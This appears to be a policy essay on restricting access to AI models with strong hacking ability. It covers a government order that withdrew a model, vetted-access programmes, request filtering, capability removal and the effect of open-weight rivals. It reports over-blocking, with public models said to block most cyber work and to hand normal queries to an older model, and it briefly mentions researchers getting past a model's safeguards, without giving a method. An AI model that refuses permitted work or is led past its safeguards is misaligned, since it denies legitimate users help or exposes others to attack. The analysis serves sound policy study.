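Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the documents in September. It argues that the executive is choosing, without oversight, which companies may release products and which customers may have them (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of the records identify "trusted partners" with early access to a model, and the government says it drew these names from confidential customer lists. The government also claims that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

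The partners' names may need to stay secret, because attackers might target organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must be secret too. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, so that developers know whether their model is covered.

Nobody could keep using the models after the June order, so it provides no evidence on whether users defy a ban they think unfair, even if most people thought this one was. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed within hours, under the threat of criminal and civil penalties. Resentment is more likely to affect the help that companies give voluntarily. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to report it if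 the report could take the product off the market that evening. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, but the government depends on such reports to learn about jailbreaks.

### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

People may also reject a limit because they distrust the company that recommended it. Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. After it announced Mythos in April, foreign governments and businesses clamoured for access to find and fix flaws in their own software. The same hacking ability made the model both dangerous and attractive to customers, so a sceptic could reasonably see the warning as an advertisement.

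Sacks had made a related accusation in October 2025, that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company could want this without exaggerating a danger to win customers, or the other way around. But either motive gives it a reason to warn people whether or not the danger is real.

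How much a warning should worry people depends on how often the company would issue one about a safe model. Suppose that 20 models in 100 are dangerous and that companies warn about 18 of them. If warnings help sales, companies might also warn about 48 of the 80 safe models. Only 27% of the models with warnings would then be dangerous:

$$\frac{18}{18+48}\approx 27\%$$

If warnings were costly, companies might warn about only 4 of the safe models, and the figure would be 82%. A warning is therefore more believable if it costs the company something. Restricting Mythos to selected organisations presumably cost Anthropic sales, at least at first, though exclusivity can also make a product more desirable.

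The events of June made the suspicion worse. After stressing how dangerous the technology was, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. Both statements can be true, because the warnings concerned what the model could do without safeguards, while the defence concerned what one jailbreak had extracted. Sacks instead accused the company of putting the availability of its consumer model ahead of safety, which he called inconsistent with its safety-first image. Anthropic also described the jailbreak as narrow, while officials told Fox Business that it opened the model's full hacking abilities, and neither side is neutral in that dispute.

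The best answer would come from outside testers whom the company did not choose and cannot silence. They would compare the model with its rivals and publish their findings, leaving out details that would help attackers. Something similar happened in June, when Anthropic showed the research behind the dispute to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert. She concluded that the controls on Fable 5 "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. Her judgement deserves weight, but Anthropic had picked her. Days earlier, Amodei himself had proposed that the government be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. It would also help if companies made specific predictions about harm that later events could prove wrong.

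A company's motive does not settle whether its warning is true. A smoke-alarm manufacturer profits from fear of fire, and houses still burn down.

### Whether expected defiance counts against a ban

If a government has good evidence that many people will defy a ban on an AI tool, the case for the ban is arguably weaker. A ban restricts people's freedom, so it needs to do enough good to justify that, and it will do less good if many people ignore it. It may also do harm by pushing people towards tools without safeguards or making them less willing to follow other rules. Lawmakers who can foresee these results should count them, as they would count the cost of enforcement.

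The obvious objection to dropping rules because people would defy them is that this lets the people least willing to obey decide which rules exist. Any group could defeat a law by promising to break it. People who obey the law or are protected by it would then have less say than people who threaten to break it. It would be perverse, for example, to drop a ban on AI-assisted fraud because fraudsters object to it.

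Both sides have a point, and they can be reconciled by treating defiance as evidence of a ban's likely effects rather than as an objection in itself. A fraudster doesn't deserve an exemption because he refuses to obey. But a ban that stopped only honest people from using a tool and left fraud untouched would not help his victims.

The number of people who defy a ban matters less than who they are. If harmful and harmless users are equally likely to disobey, greater defiance shrinks the ban's benefits and its burdens in the same proportion. A worthwhile ban would stay worthwhile, though on a smaller scale, as long as enforcement is cheap and evasion does no extra harm. The trouble comes when the harmless users obey and the harmful ones don't. Imagine 1,000 people who use a model that is good at hacking. For 990 of them it is worth 10 units of benefit each, and the other 10 are attackers who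 each do 2,000 units of damage. Here are two possible bans:

| | Ban A | Ban B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users who stop | 800 | 300 |
| Attackers who stop | 2 | 5 |
| People who defy the ban | 198 | 695 |
| Damage prevented | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Benefit lost | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Net effect | −4,000 | +7,000 |

People defy Ban B far more often than Ban A, even though Ban B does good and Ban A does harm. The authorities might enforce Ban B mainly against people who scan other organisations' systems for weaknesses. Anyone who chose between the bans by counting how many people got around each would wrongly choose Ban A.

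Refusal to comply also deserves less weight when it puts other people at risk. When adults insist on using a companion chatbot that might be bad for them, this is some evidence that they value it, and they bear most of the risk. People who want a model to help them attack a hospital's computers are endangering patients who have had no say. Expected defiance is therefore a stronger argument against a ban meant to protect users from themselves than against one meant to protect other people.

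Lawyers often test a restriction for proportionality by asking whether it has a proper aim, helps achieve that aim, goes no further than necessary and does more good than harm. Preventing cyberattacks is clearly a proper aim. It is doubtful that the June order helped if other models could do the same things. Whether it went further than necessary depends partly on what was said in the disputed conversations beforehand. If the government first asked for a repair, it tried something milder. But officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Herrera and Nolan write that, according to many experts in AI security, no known technique can provide them. If those experts are right, the milder option was not really available.

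The restrictions heavily burdened people who had done nothing wrong. By Anthropic's account, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to trace every internal tool that might call on the models and to check which of their staff are foreign nationals. Only companies that intend to obey would do this. Rozenshtein points out that such controls could even bar some of Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the model they needed to repair.

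### Unjust rules and ineffective ones

A rule can fail by being unjust or by being ineffective, and defiance is mainly evidence that it is ineffective. A law that barred supporters of one political party from using chatbots would be unjust even if they all obeyed it. A speed limit is not unjust just because half of drivers ignore it, and it may still save lives. A government should repeal an unjust rule even if it works perfectly, but it might fix an ineffective one with better enforcement or a narrower scope.

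An ineffective rule can become unjust if it persists. If a college knows that most students ignore its ban on AI and does nothing, it in effect penalises honest students. Officials can also enforce a widely broken rule selectively, because they can find a violation by almost anyone they want to punish.

A government's authority to make a rule depends partly on whether it followed a lawful procedure, though such a procedure doesn't guarantee a good rule. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis for the June order plausible on its face but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". The president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully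 have created such a system without authority from Congress. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, a licensing system would also need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judges.

Someone who thinks the order is unlawful might still want people to obey it while the courts decide, because a real cyberattack could do irreversible harm, while losing access for a fortnight usually doesn't. Conversely, a government may win wide obedience to a rule it had no right to make if it listens politely, explains itself well and treats everyone alike. Officials can use procedural justice research to gain compliance, but not to determine whether they deserve it.

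## What the evidence implies for the design of access limits

The right design for an access limit depends on whose use it should prevent. An age rule for companion chatbots is meant to protect the users, so it succeeds if it lowers total use among children, and every child who signs up in defiance makes it less effective. A limit against rare catastrophic misuse, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, succeeds if it keeps out a few determined people, and it is hard to tell from usage figures whether it has done so.

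### Average use and rare misuse

Suppose that a million people use a model and that 100 of them intend serious harm. A government blocks the model. The block stops 90% of the ordinary users, who won't go to much trouble to get round it, but only 20% of the 100, who will:

| | Without the block | With the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 999,900 | 99,990 | −90% |
| People who intend harm | 100 | 80 | −20% |
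| All users | 1,000,000 | 100,070 | −90% |

Suppose a block stops 20 of 100 dangerous users. That would be a larger cut in use than any of the website blocks described earlier achieved, but if all 100 are equally dangerous, the danger falls by only a fifth. It may fall by less, because the people who get past a block are probably the more capable ones.

Publicity about a model's dangers can also increase total use while access limits reduce the danger. Suppose instead that the company keeps the model on its own servers and leaves it open to everyone, but has it refuse dangerous requests, and that these refusals stop 95% of the people who intend harm. News that the model is dangerous doubles the number of users to two million and the number who intend harm to 200. Ten of them get dangerous help, compared with 100 if there had been no limit. Total use has doubled, which is a backfire, but 90%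 fewer people get dangerous help.

In general, if publicity multiplies the number of people who intend harm by *k*, and the limit stops a share *b* of them, the limit reduces the danger only if

$$k(1-b) < 1$$

An access limit that stops 20% of the people who try to misuse a model does more harm than good if publicity raises their number by more than a quarter. A limit that stops 95% still reduces the danger unless publicity multiplies their number by twenty or more. Drawing attention to a model is therefore a much bigger mistake when the limit on it is easy to evade.

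Almost all the evidence on defiance comes from ordinary users, because researchers have no panel of would-be attackers to follow. The evidence is a reasonable guide to designing limits meant to lower total use. For limits meant to prevent rare misuse, it mainly helps officials avoid antagonising people who would not have misused the tools anyway.

### Notice, finality and review

People resist a rule most strongly before it takes effect, and according to the Technical University of Munich, this held whatever participants thought of the issue. A long notice period therefore prolongs the strongest resistance, though the research measured opinions rather than use. Notice also gives people time to stock up, as some Miami households did with detergent, or to organise, as TikTok's users did.

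But a surprise cutoff interrupts what people are doing. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, mentions that he was trying out Fable 5 when it disappeared. Haitham Mengad, the music entrepreneur who came to see open models as an alternative, told Hürriyet Daily News that losing it made him realise "it's almost like a drug". Such interruptions may help explain why so many people turned to evasion tools when China blocked Instagram overnight, and then used them to reach other blocked sites.

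Whether to give notice before ending access depends largely on how people get the product. When a service runs on a company's servers, a rush of sign-ups does little lasting damage, because access ends for everyone on the same day. Notice then does little harm and gives customers time to finish their work or move it. When people can download the product, notice encourages them to keep a copy. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, any notice gives them more time to do so.

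People also seem to accept a rule more readily when they believe it is certain to take effect. This favors presenting a limit as final, but the evidence comes from only two studies, both of attitudes. A final rule is hard to correct, and a limit on an AI model can become pointless within months if rivals catch up.

A review date would force officials to reconsider the limit. No study appears to have tested how review dates affect defiance, and setting one could revive the hope that resistance will succeed. Officials might reduce that risk by keeping the limit fully in force until the review and stating beforehand what evidence would change it. A review a year away would probably encourage less protest than a vote next week, but that is a guess.

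### Tools, uses and alternatives

A government can ban a tool or forbid particular uses of it. Nobody seems to have compared how much defiance the two provoke. The argument for forbidding only particular uses is that most people can still use the tool for what they want, so fewer have a reason to evade the limit or look for another product.

A ban on access can also cut off many people it wasn't aimed at. Masnick explains that the order against Fable 5 cut off every customer because Anthropic didn't know which were foreign nationals.

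A rule that forbids certain uses has a different drawback, because someone has to monitor for them. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. When it applied the same requirement to Fable 5, some large companies avoided the model, according to Masnick.

Some people have good reasons to use AI tools in ways that would be dangerous if others did so. A security researcher needs to find the same flaws that an attacker would exploit, and is probably also good at evading limits. Giving her a lawful route to access gives her a reason not to evade them. The best evidence for this comes from ICML, where most reviewers seem to have obeyed a ban that they could have avoided by choosing the other policy. But ICML had no comparison group of reviewers who weren't given a choice. A lawful route also requires someone to check applicants, and an impostor may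 still get through.

An acceptable substitute might also reduce evasion, but the evidence is mixed. Many Ukrainians moved from VKontakte to Facebook, while most viewing on the restricted American adult sites continued despite free substitutes. Both studies recorded real behaviour, but neither varied the substitute, so they can't isolate its effect. A substitute can be worse than the original, as when prohibition shifts people towards stronger products.

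The provider can avoid that by supplying the substitute itself. When Fable 5 detected a possibly harmful purpose, it passed the user to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the user still got help. No one has published measurements of whether this makes people less likely to try to bypass the safeguards or leave for a rival.

### What to tell people

In Bushman and Stack's experiment, warnings attracted people to violent films but plain information did not. This favours a notice that describes what a model can do over one that tells people to keep away. The choice probably matters most for obscure products, since warnings did not attract people in tests with realistic packaging.

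A notice can also be too gentle. Asking online workers directly not to use AI worked better than hinting that they shouldn't. Officials should probably state the rule directly and describe the danger in neutral terms.

Giving reasons has somewhat better support, since Granulo and colleagues found that people objected less to a coming rule after learning how it would benefit society. Reasons are also part of treating people fairly, which may encourage compliance. When a chatbot refused a request, though, giving a reason clearly helped only if refusals were rare.

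Attackers also read notices about access limits, which is a drawback of making those notices accurate and open. Stating that a model is unusually good at hacking attracts people who want to hack. Officials can reduce this risk by describing the kind of harm they fear without explaining how to cause it, but they cannot explain an access limit convincingly without revealing that the model is powerful.

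### Release to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their most permissive security tools for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large partners, plus more than 40 other organisations, would use the unreleased Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, and said it first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs of models in its class. It also promised to report publicly what it had learned within 90 days, which set a modest review date.

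OpenAI was letting in many more people, expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company checks individuals' identities automatically, and argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Approved users get fewer refusals, and in April those in the highest tiers could request a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work.

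A small programme is safer partly because it has fewer users who might intend harm. In the invented example, one user in 10,000 does. If a company picked 200 organisations and 50 people in each used the model, those 10,000 people would include about one such person on average, even if the company knew nothing about anyone's intentions. A programme that takes applications loses this protection, because the people who intend harm will apply. If all 100 such people in the example apply and the checks stop 90%, ten get in. The quality of the checks therefore matters much more in a programme that takes applications.

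An identity check establishes who someone is but not what they intend, and a thief can take over an honest person's account. OpenAI has addressed account theft. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 2026 individual members had to log in with a key stored on a physical device or return to the standard level of access. Each added step also makes lawful access more work, and a volunteer who maintains free software in her spare time may not bother with it.

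The main drawback of a small programme is exclusion, since a water company outside it faces the same attackers as one inside. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Anthropic has since moved towards graded access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October. Researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the middle tier, which also covers authorised attacks to test systems. The highest tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic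 and the US government vet the group's members together.

### Blocking risky requests in a public model

Blocking requests leaves nearly everyone with a working product. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted users. It attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where the public model's safeguards intervened.

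Access limits hinder legitimate users much more in security work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models "block most cyber work", and the company is still trying to reduce the number of harmless programming requests they block. Masnick reports that users of Fable 5 complained that it handed normal queries to the older model.

Some of this is unavoidable when misuse is rare. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,900 ordinary users in the example, it blocks about 10,000 people. Even if it also catches all 100 who intend harm, 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Each wrongly blocked user has a reason to try a rival, so a lawful route matters a great deal for this kind of limit.

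Safeguards can also fail. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking ability, and that it knew of no other company that had. A week later it released Fable 5, with safeguards meant to keep that ability from the public, and within days Amazon's researchers had found a way past them. A company can repair a safeguard on its own servers or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the model's files.

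### Removing a capability in training

A developer that plans to publish its model's files can try to leave out dangerous abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company said it aimed not to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

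Moonshot also published a rare comparison with and without the removal. Its test asked models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These are the results, including two other open-weight models that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, lists:

| Model | Tasks solved |
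|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier reasonably calls the result more modest than Moonshot implies. The removal also changed little about what attackers could get, since DeepSeek's model already scored higher than the released version. Publishing the unfiltered model would have raised the best open score in this table by about five points.

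Still, removing an ability from an open model has an advantage over adding safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If a model lacks the ability, users have nothing to bypass, although people with the files can train it further. Removal should also provoke little reactance, because nobody has used the stronger version and lost it. But defenders get a weaker tool too, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations secure older software that receives little attention.

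### Open-weight rivals and the value of delay

A limit on one provider prevents less harm if people can get a similar model elsewhere. Return to the 100 people who intend harm and a closed service that keeps out 95 of them. If they have no alternative, the danger falls by 95%. Suppose that the 95 turn to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them. The remaining danger, measured in attackers with full access, is

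$$5 + 95 \times 0.5 = 52.5$$

so the limit has cut the danger by a little under half. If the open model is 90% as useful, the cut is less than 10%. The limit works exactly as well as before at keeping people out of the closed service, so the provider's own records would not reveal the difference.

In July 2026, open models were still well behind leading US models in cyberattack ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot's own figures for K3.1 Pro suggest a large improvement within three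 months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier AISI estimate that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Governments could lengthen the lag if several set similar limits. In October, China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws and ban exports of technology for generating malware, Baptista reports. University of Pennsylvania professor Ethan Mollick predicted in Hürriyet Daily News that China won't want Mythos-level models to be open either if they are risky.

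A limit that lasts only a few months can still be useful if defenders use the time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and presented Project Glasswing as a way to prepare. The project's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's figures in Claims Journal. Some fixes also came faster. Anthropic reported in an early update that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

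Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and Anthropic identifies these steps as the bottleneck. Suppose an access limit delays attackers by six months. If defenders fix 5% of the remaining serious flaws each month, $0.95^6$, or about 74%, are still unfixed when attackers get a comparable model. If they fix 15% a month, only 38% are. Faster repair can therefore make the same delay far more valuable.

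The record so far is mixed. When Anthropic (2026) launched a larger defence programme in October, it said Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. These are the company's accounts of its own policy, and no independent study has estimated how many attacks the delay prevented. The argument for delay is also stronger for software than for other dangers. Six months is long enough to repair many programs, but usually too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen.
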